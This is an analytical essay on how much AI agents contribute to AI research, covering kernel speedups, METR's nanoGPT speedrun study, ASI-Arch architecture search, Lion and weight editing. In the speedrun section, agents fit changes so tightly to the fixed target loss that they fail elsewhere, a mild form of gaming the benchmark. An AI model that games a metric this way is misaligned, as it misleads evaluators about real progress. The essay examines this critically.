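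Faster kernels also speed up only part of a real system. According to *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), generated kernels could replace operations that take up 8.9% to 16.8% of a transformer's running time, and the share shrinks as the model grows. Doubling the speed of those operations would therefore save at most 8.4% of the total time. For a recommendation model, which ranks items such as products or videos, the share was 58.2%. Transformers leave less room because engineers have already optimized them heavily. The study tested only single-operation kernels, on one type of GPU and with one model per family, so agents that rewrite whole attention layers may reach more.

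### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test before release. The model has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's safety report for Mythos Preview, reports speedups of 17 times for Claude Opus 4.5 and 34 times for Claude Opus 4.6.

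Anthropic doesn't list the changes behind the 52-fold speedup, but they must be engineering optimisations, because the checks stay the same and Claude has to reach the same result with less work or less waiting. Speedups from separate fixes multiply, so five fixes that each make the code 2.2 times as fast would together give $2.2^5 \approx 52$. Typical targets in training code are slow data loading, needlessly high precision, and operations that run one by one when they could be fused.

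Anthropic warns that the size of this speedup also depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a real-world training speedup. The room for improvement can be large, since the expert-written kernels in *D2K-Bench* use techniques that were already public and run about 42 times as fast as plain PyTorch.

The comparison across models is more informative than the comparison with people, because every model started from the same code. The rise from 3 to 52 in eleven months is a big improvement in how well models carry out this kind of work. Anthropic's human figure of 4 is for four to eight hours of work, and a person with a month might get well past it.

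Anthropic answers the objection that this is only engineering by arguing that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On that view, an agent that can only scale, fix and retry can still do most of what moves AI forward. The argument is plausible for the years between paradigms, and it fits the estimate by Genewein and colleagues that efficiency gains come largely from many small changes. But in making it, Anthropic concedes that agents have so far contributed by carrying out the work.

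### What Karpathy's autoresearch found

In March 2026, Karpathy ran autoresearch, the five-minute loop described earlier, on nanochat, his open-source project for training a small chatbot. He had been adjusting nanochat by hand and thought it was already well tuned.

The agent worked on a 12-layer version of the model, using five-minute training runs. The roughly 20 changes it kept also worked on a 24-layer version, according to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%, which is about 0.6% per change. The transfer to the larger model matters more than the 11%, because the agent could easily have found tricks that help only in five-minute runs.

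Published accounts name two of the fixes, one of which concerned attention. If the scores that enter the softmax are all small, the attention weights come out nearly equal. Multiplying the scores by a constant greater than 1 increases the differences between the weights. The AI Corner reports that nanochat lacked this multiplier and that the agent found good values for it. Researchers have known that the scale of attention scores matters since at least the transformer paper, which divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to address the opposite problem of scores that are too large.

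The other fix was to add regularisation, a penalty that keeps parameters from growing too large. According to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026), nanochat applied none to its value embeddings, which are extra numbers for each token that feed directly into the attention layers. Regularisation is a standard textbook technique. The agent noticed that an expert had left out two standard things. This was useful, and he would have needed time to find them himself, but neither fix was a new idea.

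Some critics said the approach itself was also old. They pointed to AutoML, the automated search for better settings and network designs that Google and Microsoft had used for years (Fortune, 2026). Karpathy replied that older methods such as neural architecture search were not nearly as powerful. The approaches do differ, since AutoML systems tend to change things at random or by evolution, while a language model can read papers and form a hypothesis about what to try. The two known fixes are what one would expect from an agent that has broad knowledge of the literature and can keep testing ideas for a long time.

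The same method works on ordinary software. Willison (2026) describes how Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, the company's system for building web pages from templates. Dozens of tiny optimisations made it 53% faster.

### Two years of human records

The nanoGPT speedrun is a harder test than any of these because dozens of people have already competed to remove its inefficiencies. By April 2026, they had set 82 records and cut the training time by a factor of 33 on the same eight GPUs.

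METR (2026) sorted the first 77 speedrun records by origin, with the help of Claude Code. Techniques taken directly from papers or libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques by a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun by a further factor of 1.6. Most of the gain came from catching up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with about a third of the later ones, because contributors had by then used up the obvious existing techniques.

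Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person. Hiverge improved distributed training and the control of skip connections, Locus fused two steps of the loss calculation into one kernel, and Aster improved a kernel's use of memory. Station raised the lowest learning rate, began training on shorter texts, and found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings for months. METR rated all four records as shallow or moderate in depth, and as imported or adapted. It adds that they resemble recent human records, so four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

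### What $10,000 of agent time bought

In July 2026, METR (2026) tested agents on the speedrun directly and compared their cost with that of people. It measured the expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than humans for the same money below this amount, and less above it.

To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The six records took about 142 hours and improved the time by 9.8% in total, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind every record, and raised the model's estimates because the contributors' own figures were 58% higher. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500.

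The contributors reported spending most of their time on failed attempts. One spent about 20 hours looking through model weights and test data before finding the hypothesis behind a 0.7% gain. Each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs in total, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR estimates that inventing a technique took about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as importing one.

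METR started the agents from record 78, which took about 86 seconds. Six models each had 32 GPUs and up to $10,000 to spend over five days, including the cost of experiments. METR then re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, because training times vary from run to run and an agent that keeps its best scores will also keep some that were due to luck.

The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared on re-running. GPT-5.5 kept an improvement of about 1%, with an expenditure horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 kept one of about 1.5%, with a horizon of $3,300. At METR's rate, people would have spent about $3,750 to get the 1.5% improvement, well under the $10,000 budget. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, though, and METR thinks a better scaffold would lower the cost without increasing the gain much.

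The horizons depend strongly on the assumed price of human work, which is the least certain number in the study. If a 1% gain costs $1,000 in human work, Claude Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if the gain costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The size of the gains doesn't depend on this assumption.

Larger gains on older code can be misleading because agents may reuse improvements that people have already made. When METR started agents from a November 2024 speedrun record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements, and named one that people had added two records later. METR left these runs out of its results. None of the models showed knowledge of the records after number 78, so METR treats what the agents found there as genuine discoveries.

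### How original the agents' ideas were

METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to judge each change. The main changes are listed here with the gains the agents measured during their runs. Those gains add up to more than the gains that remained after re-running.

| Agent | Change | Gain | Maintainer's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Shorter training schedule, with a larger share for the last stage | 0.6–0.8% | Accept, good |
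| Claude Opus 4.8 | Shorter attention span in some layers during the last stage | About 0.6% | Accept, less general |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Training past the end of the schedule until the model hits the target | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Averaging the final layer's weights over recent steps | 0.5% | Accept, good |
| GPT-5.5 | Freezing part of the network just before the target | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |
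| GPT-5.5 | A faster program for loading the training data | 0.4% | Accept, good |

None of the agents' changes comes close to a new method. The maintainer called the data loader the "coolest one" of the batch. GPT-5.5 had timed each training step in its logs and found where the GPUs were waiting, which is engineering optimisation of a kind that human contributors often submit. Most of the other changes are tuning. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, largely permutations of the same three settings, and the maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He estimated that about 70% of the ideas would be worth merging, but expected them to be less useful for other models than typical human contributions.

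The rejected changes are a milder form of the ReLU trick. Because the speedrun's target loss is fixed, an agent can gain by tuning the last few steps before the loss reaches it. The maintainer thought the techniques, such as freezing layers late in training, were reasonable, but the agents had fitted them so closely to the target that they would fail in other settings.

These results also help interpret Anthropic's 52-fold speedup from the same spring. Claude Opus 4.8 is a different model from Mythos Preview, but I doubt that this explains the gap between a 52-fold speedup and a 1.5% one. Most of the gap probably comes from the starting code, since people had already spent two years making the speedrun's code fast.

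METR's study didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out. GPT-6 Astra is newer still, and in *D2K-Bench* it was twice as fast on its own as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a new run of METR's test could well show larger gains. METR also measured only agents working alone. People who use agents as assistants might do better than people or agents alone, but nobody has yet tested this on the speedrun.

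### How small steps add up

It would be wrong to dismiss a gain of 1% or 1.5%, because the speedrun's own history consists mostly of small steps. If each of the 82 records had made training faster by the same fraction $g$, then

$$(1+g)^{82} = 33, \qquad g = 33^{1/82} - 1 \approx 0.044$$

An average gain of 4.4% per record is enough for a 33-fold speedup, but the actual gains were uneven. Since record 19, contributors have cut the time by 57%, making training about 2.3 times as fast, over about 64 records that averaged only 1.3% each. The earlier records averaged around 15%, when contributors could still import known techniques.

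GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 therefore each made a gain about the size of one recent human record. METR estimates that people spent around $200,000 worth of time on the records since number 19, a small sum for a frontier laboratory. If agents could keep finding improvements of 1.5%, 47 of them would double the speed, and about 235 would match the 33-fold gain.

It is unclear whether agents can keep finding improvements. On the speedrun, the cost for humans of each 1% gain stayed about the same as the time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. The agents gained quickly at first and then slowed. For the better models, each doubling of spending bought roughly the same gain, so each further 1% cost more than the last. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model predicts this slowdown between one generation of models and the next.

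Compounding gains also help a frontier laboratory only if they carry over to much larger models. Muon's gains did, but METR suspects that tricks specific to small-scale training will not. An agent could improve the speedrun by 1% fifty times and still contribute little to the next frontier model if all fifty improvements depend on the speedrun's eight GPUs and exact target loss.

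## ASI-Arch and network designs proposed by agents

The agents in the speedrun mostly adjusted the training of a network that people had designed. ASI-Arch, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutions, redesigns part of the network itself. In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that ASI-Arch had run 1,773 experiments by itself and found 106 new state-of-the-art designs for one kind of layer. They compared the results to AlphaGo's 37th move. The paper makes the most direct public claim so far that agents have invented architectures.

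### Why researchers want cheaper attention

In a standard transformer, attention compares each token's query with the key of every earlier token. A text of $n$ tokens needs about $n^2/2$ comparisons, so 1,000 tokens take half a million and 100,000 tokens take 5 billion. While the model writes, it also has to store the key and value of every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the text.

Linear attention, which researchers proposed in 2020, avoids both costs by leaving out the softmax. Without the softmax, the multiplications can happen in a different order:

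$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,(k_i^T q_n) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i k_i^T\Big) q_n = M_n q_n, \qquad M_n = M_{n-1} + v_n k_n^T$$

The matrix $M$ is a running summary of the text, and its size doesn't depend on the text's length. The model adds to $M$ once and reads from it once per token, so the total computation grows in proportion to $n$.

The price is a less accurate memory. Reading $M$ with an old key returns the right value mixed with bits of other values whose keys are similar, and the mixture gets worse as the text gets longer. DeltaNet, a human design whose update rule dates from 2021, reduces the problem by checking what the memory already returns for the new key and storing only the correction:

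$$M_n = M_{n-1} + \beta_n\,(v_n - M_{n-1}k_n)\,k_n^T$$

If $k_n$ has length 1 and $\beta_n = 1$, then $M_n k_n = v_n$, so the memory returns exactly the new value. Gated DeltaNet adds a learned gate that lets old content fade. Mamba2, from a related family called state-space models, also lets the input control how fast its memory fades. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet and competed against the other two, which humans designed.

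### Automated design before language models

Neural architecture search dates from 2016, when two Google researchers trained one network to propose designs for others. Later versions used evolution or gradient descent to choose designs, but people still chose the building blocks and the ways to connect them. Liu and colleagues call these methods "sophisticated selection algorithms rather than creative agents".

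Two other Google projects gave the search more freedom. AutoML-Zero (2020) started from elementary mathematical operations and evolved whole learning programs. It rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way of training them, both decades old. Primer (2021) started from a transformer and evolved its code. Most of its gain came from two small changes. One squared the output of an activation function, and the other added a short convolution after the query, key and value steps, which mixes each token with the few before it. Contributors to the nanoGPT speedrun later adopted the squared activation, but neither project produced a replacement for the transformer.

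Language models can now also do the design work that this older method left to people. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a starting architecture and the search space around it, and a conventional algorithm then searches that space. In ASI-Arch, a language model writes every candidate architecture.

### How ASI-Arch works

ASI-Arch divides the work among three roles. The researcher picks one of the ten best designs so far at random, looks at four others from further down the top 50, then rewrites the code of the design it picked and writes a short motivation for the change. A language model compares this motivation with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects the proposal if it is only a variation on one of them. Another check rejects code that needs too much computation or gives the network access to the token it should predict.

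The engineer trains the new design. If the code crashes, it reads the error log and repairs the code. It also stops runs that take far longer than others. The analyst then compares the results with those of the parent design and the parent's other descendants to work out which change helped.

ASI-Arch's memory contains past experiments and nearly 100 papers on linear attention selected by people. A language model turned each paper into one to three entries that describe a problem, a solution and its background. When the analyst finds a weakness in a design, ASI-Arch searches the memory for solutions to similar problems. So the agents start with summaries of what human experts had already tried.

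The evaluator combines two measurements with an opinion:

$$\text{fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_\text{loss}) + \sigma(\Delta_\text{benchmark}) + \text{judge}\big]$$

The first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet, and the function $\sigma$ maps each to a fixed range. The third is a grade from a language model, which considers novelty and complexity as well as performance. On its grading scale, DeltaNet is a 5 and Gated DeltaNet, a human design, is a 10, the maximum. One third of the score therefore depends on a language model's judgment, with a human design as the standard for the top grade.

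ASI-Arch also discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because such a low loss usually means that the network has access to the answers. This is a sensible precaution, but it would throw out a real breakthrough of that size. Among the published winners, the lowest loss in the small runs was about 6% below DeltaNet's.

The researcher agent is instructed to make bold changes, but it can only rewrite one layer. It has to keep the layer's inputs and outputs, width and number of attention heads, and it can't change the training settings. It therefore can't change the overall recipe, and people had already decided that linear attention was worth improving.

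### From 1,773 experiments to five designs

ASI-Arch tested designs at small sizes before using more computing power on the best ones. It first trained networks of 20 million parameters on 1 billion tokens. It then enlarged promising designs to 340 million parameters and trained them on the same amount of text. Each stage used about 10,000 GPU-hours.

The published numbers come from three accounts of the same search: the original and revised versions of Liu and colleagues' 2025 preprint, and *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results again as part of a broader system from the same group.

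| | ASI-Arch, 2025 preprint | ASI-Arch, current version | ASI-Evolve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments | 1,773 | 1,773 | 1,773 |
| Past the first filter | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Promoted to 340 million parameters | About 400 | About 150 | Not stated |
| Better than the baseline at that size | 106 | 105 | 105 |
| Size of the final five | 340 million | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Training text for the final five | 15 billion tokens | 15 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
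| Best gain over DeltaNet, in points | 1.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The last two columns disagree about the training text, but the two papers report identical scores, so at least one column must be wrong. SpectralContextMixer, a design on the 2025 list, is missing from the current one. Its loss in the small runs was higher than DeltaNet's, so by the paper's rule it should not have reached the second stage.

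If 1,350 of the 1,773 designs beat DeltaNet in the first stage, the pass rate was 76%. That rate is less impressive because most designs were based on one of the ten best so far, which had usually beaten DeltaNet already. Xu and colleagues instead describe the 1,350 as the number of candidates the system generated in 1,773 rounds, which would mean the other 423 rounds produced no usable design.

The small runs predicted the larger ones only roughly. HyenaMAFR had the highest benchmark score at 20 million parameters, 4.09 points above Gated DeltaNet, but its lead shrank to 1.28 at 340 million. OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter started with a lead of 0.43 and ended with the largest, 2.48. The small tests used only 500 questions per benchmark. At 37% accuracy, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.37 \times 0.63/500}$, or about 2.2 points on one benchmark and 0.8 on an average of seven. Several of the eventual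 winners had leads of less than 0.8 points in the small runs.

Liu and colleagues also claim a "scaling law for scientific discovery", because the number of successful designs rose linearly with computing time. But any search with a steady success rate should show the same linear rise. The count includes every design that beats a fixed baseline, so it can keep rising even if the best design stops improving.

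### How big the gain is

The best design at 1.3 billion parameters, FusionGatedFIRNet, scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet on average over 14 tests, while Mamba2 scored 0.34 points higher than DeltaNet. The claim that the agents' gain was nearly three times that of human researchers comes from comparing these two gains. FusionGatedFIRNet scored 0.63 points higher than Mamba2.

Eight of the tests had also guided the search, and six were new. This is how accuracy, in per cent, splits between them:

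| Model | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests | All 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeltaNet (human) | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet (human) | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 (human) | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
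| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

FusionGatedFIRNet gained 1.52 points on the tests used in the search but only 0.25 on the new ones, so about 89% of its total gain came from the search tests. HierGateNet gained more on the new tests, 0.66 points, so some of the improvement carries over. AdaMultiPathGateNet barely beat DeltaNet overall and scored below Mamba2, even though it was one of only five designs kept from 1,773 experiments.

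Differences of this size may also be partly luck. Gated DeltaNet is the human-designed successor to DeltaNet, yet it scored 0.58 points lower here. On BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, Gated DeltaNet beat DeltaNet 60% to 52% at 340 million parameters but lost 54% to 61% at 1.3 billion. More than half of the 1.97-point gain in the 2025 preprint came from BoolQ, where DeltaNet happened to do badly.

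In the current version of their paper, Liu and colleagues report that the new designs also train more slowly and use more memory than DeltaNet. All the networks trained on the same amount of text, so a design that does more computation per token has an advantage that a comparison at equal compute would reduce. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the search can't guarantee designs as fast as the best human ones, because the agents work on the mathematics of the layer and don't write optimised kernels. This is a serious weakness for linear attention, which is meant to save computation.

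The tests are also far below frontier scale. Kimi K2, which used the Muon optimiser, has about 770 times as many parameters as the largest ASI-Arch networks. Instella-MoE, a small model by current standards, was trained on roughly 470 times as much text, if the figure of 15 billion tokens for ASI-Arch is correct.

### What the winning designs contain

All five finalists keep DeltaNet's memory as one pathway and add others, usually a short convolution for nearby tokens, a long convolution for more distant ones, and a direct copy of the input. A gate then sets how much each pathway contributes to the output. Most of the 105 winners have "Gate", "Fusion" or "Router" in their names, and some are so similar that they share a name.

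The finalists differ mainly in the gate. PathGateFusionNet first sets the copy's share of the output, then divides the rest among the other pathways. ContentSharpRouter learns how strongly its gate favors some pathways over others. HierGateNet sets a minimum share for each pathway, so the network can't learn to ignore one completely. AdaMultiPathGateNet adjusts the shares for every token and adds a penalty for relying on too few pathways.

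Perhaps the most interesting change is in FusionGatedFIRNet, which gives each pathway its own independent gate so that the network can use nearby and distant information at full strength together. The other gates use a softmax, whose weights sum to one, so a larger share for one pathway means smaller shares for the rest. FusionGatedFIRNet also learns how quickly each attention head's memory fades. Independent gates are much older than the transformer, though, and Gated DeltaNet already had a memory that fades.

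On the five-level scale, these designs are recombinations. Liu and colleagues write that the field was moving towards hybrids of different families, and name Jamba, a human design that alternates between them. They also liken the structure of one winning design to a mixture of experts. The comparison with AlphaGo is hard to defend because experts in linear attention would recognise every part of these designs, whereas Move 37 surprised Go experts.

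The search's records support this reading. Xu and colleagues traced 51.7% of the ideas in the 1,773 designs to the collection of human papers, 38.2% to earlier experiments and 10.1% to neither. Among the 105 winners, the share traced to neither fell to 6.6%, while the share from earlier experiments rose to 44.8%. Original ideas may have been less common among the winners because familiar ideas are safer, because the small tests favoured familiar ideas, or both.

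By a strict standard, much human work on linear attention is recombination too. Gated DeltaNet combines DeltaNet's correction rule with existing gates. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), a different team, observe in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* that each new human design in the field changed only one or two choices. ASI-Arch's winning designs are not clearly less original than the average linear attention paper, but none contains an idea as distinctive as DeltaNet's correction rule.

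### Replication and adoption

Liu and colleagues ran a shorter search twice, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model and 120 results per run. The best fitness scores were 2.52 and 2.43 out of a possible 3, so the search doesn't depend on one lucky run. In another test, GPT-5.5 rather than people collected the background papers, and the best score was 2.55. That suggests a language model can assemble the literature, at least in a field where the literature is good. But these scores include the judge's grade and come from the search stage, so they don't show that another search would find designs that still win at 1.3 billion parameters.

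They also tested selected variants on three other families of linear attention at 340 million parameters. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. GLA had the weakest baseline, so the variants seem to help weaker baselines most.

According to the newsletter AI Central, the paper was accepted at COLM 2026, the Conference on Language Modeling. It now has a more sober title, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. Acceptance means that reviewers found the work sound and interesting enough to publish, which is a lower bar than the original title set.

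Developers have adopted ASI-Arch's designs much less than the human ones. Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet, a human design, in its 80-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Next in 2025. Kimi's developers built their own variant, Kimi Delta Attention. Liu, An and colleagues cite ASI-Arch in their October 2026 study but compare their design only with human ones. ASI-Arch's code and winning designs are public, so other developers could have tried them. Evidence of adoption comes late, as it did for Muon, but ASI-Arch has been out for more than a year.

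### What ASI-Evolve adds

ASI-Evolve extends the same loop to other parts of AI development. It reports the same linear-attention results as ASI-Arch, so the two papers are evidence from only one search. Its other architecture result is a network that predicts whether a drug will bind to a protein. The agents started with DrugBAN, a human design, and entries from about 80 papers, then tested more than 100 variations.

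The final network improved on DrugBAN most for drugs absent from the training data, where AUROC rose from 79.15 to 86.09. AUROC measures how reliably a model ranks true matches above false ones, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. On BioSNAP, a standard dataset, the network scored 89.68, behind two networks designed by humans that scored 91.64 and 93.39. The agents combined a balancing procedure from optimal transport, separate summaries for parts of the drug and parts of the protein, and a gate that keeps only the strongest interactions. Xu and colleagues trace the balancing procedure to combining optimal transport with matching methods from computational biology. This is again recombination, though across fields that a single specialist might not know equally well.

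ASI-Evolve also wrote rules for cleaning training text, which mostly remove web formatting, duplicates and fragments. Networks with 3 billion parameters averaged 44.13 on 18 benchmarks when trained on the cleaned text, compared with 40.17 when trained on the original. These ordinary techniques produced a gain of 3.96 points, about four times the best gain from the linear-attention designs. The system also produced new reinforcement learning rules.

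News coverage overstated the results. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reported the gains of 0.97 and 0.34 as evidence that ASI-Evolve was nearly three times faster at improving itself. The numbers measure the accuracy of small test networks, not speed. ASI-Evolve also did not improve itself, because the language models that did the research had a different architecture from the networks they designed.

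In the same article, Xu Weixian, the paper's lead author, gives a more modest account. He told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that humans always propose the initial purpose and the core ideas, and that the system is valuable because it quickly explores a direction people have chosen. He called it "an extremely efficient collaborative system". This description fits the experiments' setup much better than the claim of artificial superintelligence does.

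### Other agents that design networks

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) records how much direction one agent received. Safdar and Saadeldin asked it to improve an image network that compares channels (feature maps) rather than positions in the image. The agent ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks and used about 2,400 GPU-hours.

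One early change brought about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10, a small image test, and progress then stalled for dozens of experiments. It resumed after the researchers gave the agent access to the literature and allowed it to change the code more freely, though they changed several things at once. Later they asked for bolder ideas and listed five example directions, all of which the agent eventually adapted. Its final network was usable on ImageNet, a much larger test, but below the state of the art.

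Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to the workflow. The agent kept a change only if it immediately beat the current best, which ruled out ideas that needed two or three steps to improve the result. The agent also became more cautious after bold ideas failed. It rediscovered several well-known results, but it also overturned one standard design choice that doesn't suit this unusual type of network. The study follows one agent on one problem, so other agents might behave differently.

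Liu, An and colleagues designed their search partly to avoid such dead ends. They gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering and dynamical systems, along with private notes and a shared record of results. The team had 80 attempts, and 63 of them led to a trained network. The researchers used the same amount of computation to train each design, so a design that needed more computation to process the same text was trained on less of it. They rejected any design that trained more than 20% slower than the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2.

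The best result, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector $c$ to the memory matrix. For a key $k$, the memory predicts the value

$$\hat{v} = Mk + c$$

This has the same form as the equation for a straight line, $y = ax + b$. The vector $c$ holds information common to all keys, and the matrix $M$ holds what is specific to each. When the prediction is wrong, the network corrects $c$ first and then uses $M$ to fit the remaining error.

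Four agents contributed to the design in sequence. The first added the vector, based on a published human method. The second changed the reference point for the keys, and the third, with a background in adaptive filtering, rescaled the corrections. The next version corrected the matrix before the vector, which improved next-token prediction but weakened reasoning and retrieval. In response, a fourth agent reversed the order, which gave the final design. People chose the problem, the baseline and the agents' backgrounds, but the order of the updates was the agents' own idea.

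The design falls between recombination and a new method because it makes a structural change to a known component. At 1.3 billion parameters, it beat Gated DeltaNet-2 by 1.88 points on common-sense tests, 0.43 on artificial retrieval tests and 0.89 on retrieval from real documents. Its leads over the best of the three human designs in each category were 0.63, 0.43 and 0.24 points.

Comparison runs suggest that the team's organisation mattered. The best score on the search's own scale fell from 1.04 to 0.54 without the scientific backgrounds and to 0.56 without private notes. These are single runs, though, and identical searches ended with somewhat different scores in ASI-Arch's reruns. The choice of evaluator also mattered. When the agents optimised only next-token prediction, they found a network that was much better on one language test but worse on the other measures.

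Context-First DeltaNet is the better case for an agent's own architectural idea, because the paper controls for cost and documents where each step came from. It appeared only in October 2026, so other groups have had little time to test it.

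## Machine-found training rules and direct editing of weights

ASI-Arch's agents could rewrite one layer of a network but could not change its training settings. Other systems have searched for better training methods, some before language-model agents existed. Two of these searches produced learning rules that outperformed human-designed ones. In November 2026, several groups had language models change a network's weights (its parameters) directly, without any training.

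### Lion, an optimiser found by search

The optimiser Lion came from a Google project described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers treated an optimiser as a short program and used an evolutionary search to rewrite it. The search started from AdamW and randomly added, deleted or altered lines. It tested each candidate by training a small network, then tested the most promising ones on larger networks. The researchers then simplified the winning program.

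What remained fits in three lines. Let $g_t$ be the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss for each parameter, and $m_t$ a running average of past gradients:

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\text{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\theta_{t-1}\big), \qquad m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t$$

Lion's sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative, so every parameter moves by the same amount $\eta$, apart from a small pull towards zero. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it doesn't keep a record of how large each parameter's gradients have been. With the default settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the newest gradient has a weight of 10% in the update but 1% in the average that Lion carries forward.

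Chen and colleagues reported that Lion cut the computation for pretraining some image models by up to a factor of five. On language models, it performed about as well as Adam or better. Its advantage grew with the number of examples processed in each training step.

signSGD had already taken the sign of an averaged gradient in 2018. The search added the use of two different averages, one for the update and one for the memory. Lion is therefore a useful recombination with a small modification. Google used it in the model that predicts clicks on search ads, and MosaicML trained its open language model MPT-7B with it in 2023. But Lion never displaced AdamW in open frontier models, whereas the human-designed Muon later did.

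### DeepMind's discovered reinforcement-learning rule

Lion changes how a network follows its gradient. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched for a more basic rule, one that sets what a network should predict while it learns from rewards and how it should correct those predictions.

People normally decide this. In most reinforcement learning, the network learns to predict the value of a situation, meaning the total reward it can expect from there. DeepMind gave its game-playing networks extra outputs with no assigned meaning, alongside a few conventional ones. A second network, the meta-network, read a stretch of play, with its predictions and rewards, and produced a target for each output. The player adjusted its parameters $\theta$ to move its outputs closer to the targets, and DeepMind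 adjusted the meta-network's parameters $\eta$ so that players trained this way earned more reward:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\, D\big(\text{targets}_\eta,\ \text{outputs}_\theta\big), \qquad \eta' = \eta + \beta\,\nabla_\eta\, J(\theta')$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between targets and outputs, and $J$ is the reward that the player earns after learning. The second step computes the gradient back through the player's learning, which takes a lot of computing power when many players learn many games.

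The rule found on 57 Atari games scored higher on them than any published method, including DeepMind's own MuZero. It also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used in the search. Searching on a more varied set of games produced a stronger rule. When the researchers examined the outputs to which they had assigned no meaning, they found information about upcoming events, such as large rewards, that ordinary value predictions did not capture.

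This rule is the best candidate for a new training method found by a machine, because no person chose what the network should predict. People did supply the meta-network, the idea of learning from targets, and the technique of following gradients through learning. The rule also consists of a neural network's weights, so researchers can't write it down and reason about it as easily as they can with Lion.

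DeepMind released code for the rule, but the reinforcement-learning recipes that language-model developers publish generally use rules designed by people, such as DeepSeek's GRPO. Games give frequent, clear rewards, so a rule that works well in games may not work well for training a chatbot.

Neither search used a language model to propose ideas, but language-model agents now write training methods too. Examples include ASI-Evolve's reinforcement-learning rules and the mitigation methods of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers.

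### How GPT-6 Astra edited a small model

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), from MIT CSAIL, introduced a different approach in which a language model reads another network's weights as numbers and writes new ones without using gradients. The paper's best-known experiment used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small language model from Alibaba. When this model reasons before answering, it often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. It hit the limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of its answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems.

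GPT-6 Astra received the weights, a Python session and 50 forward passes, or runs of the small model on practice problems. *Tree-Ising* (2026), a follow-up study, divides Astra's work into three phases: identifying the layers to change, defining what the edit should achieve, and searching for the exact new weights.

Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the model's hidden state, the list of 1,024 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Two layers, 15 and 19, wrote along this direction. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, worked out the edit from the published weights. If $W$ is the affected part of a layer's output matrix and $u$ the direction, with length 1, then

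$$W' = W - 6\,uu^{\top}W$$

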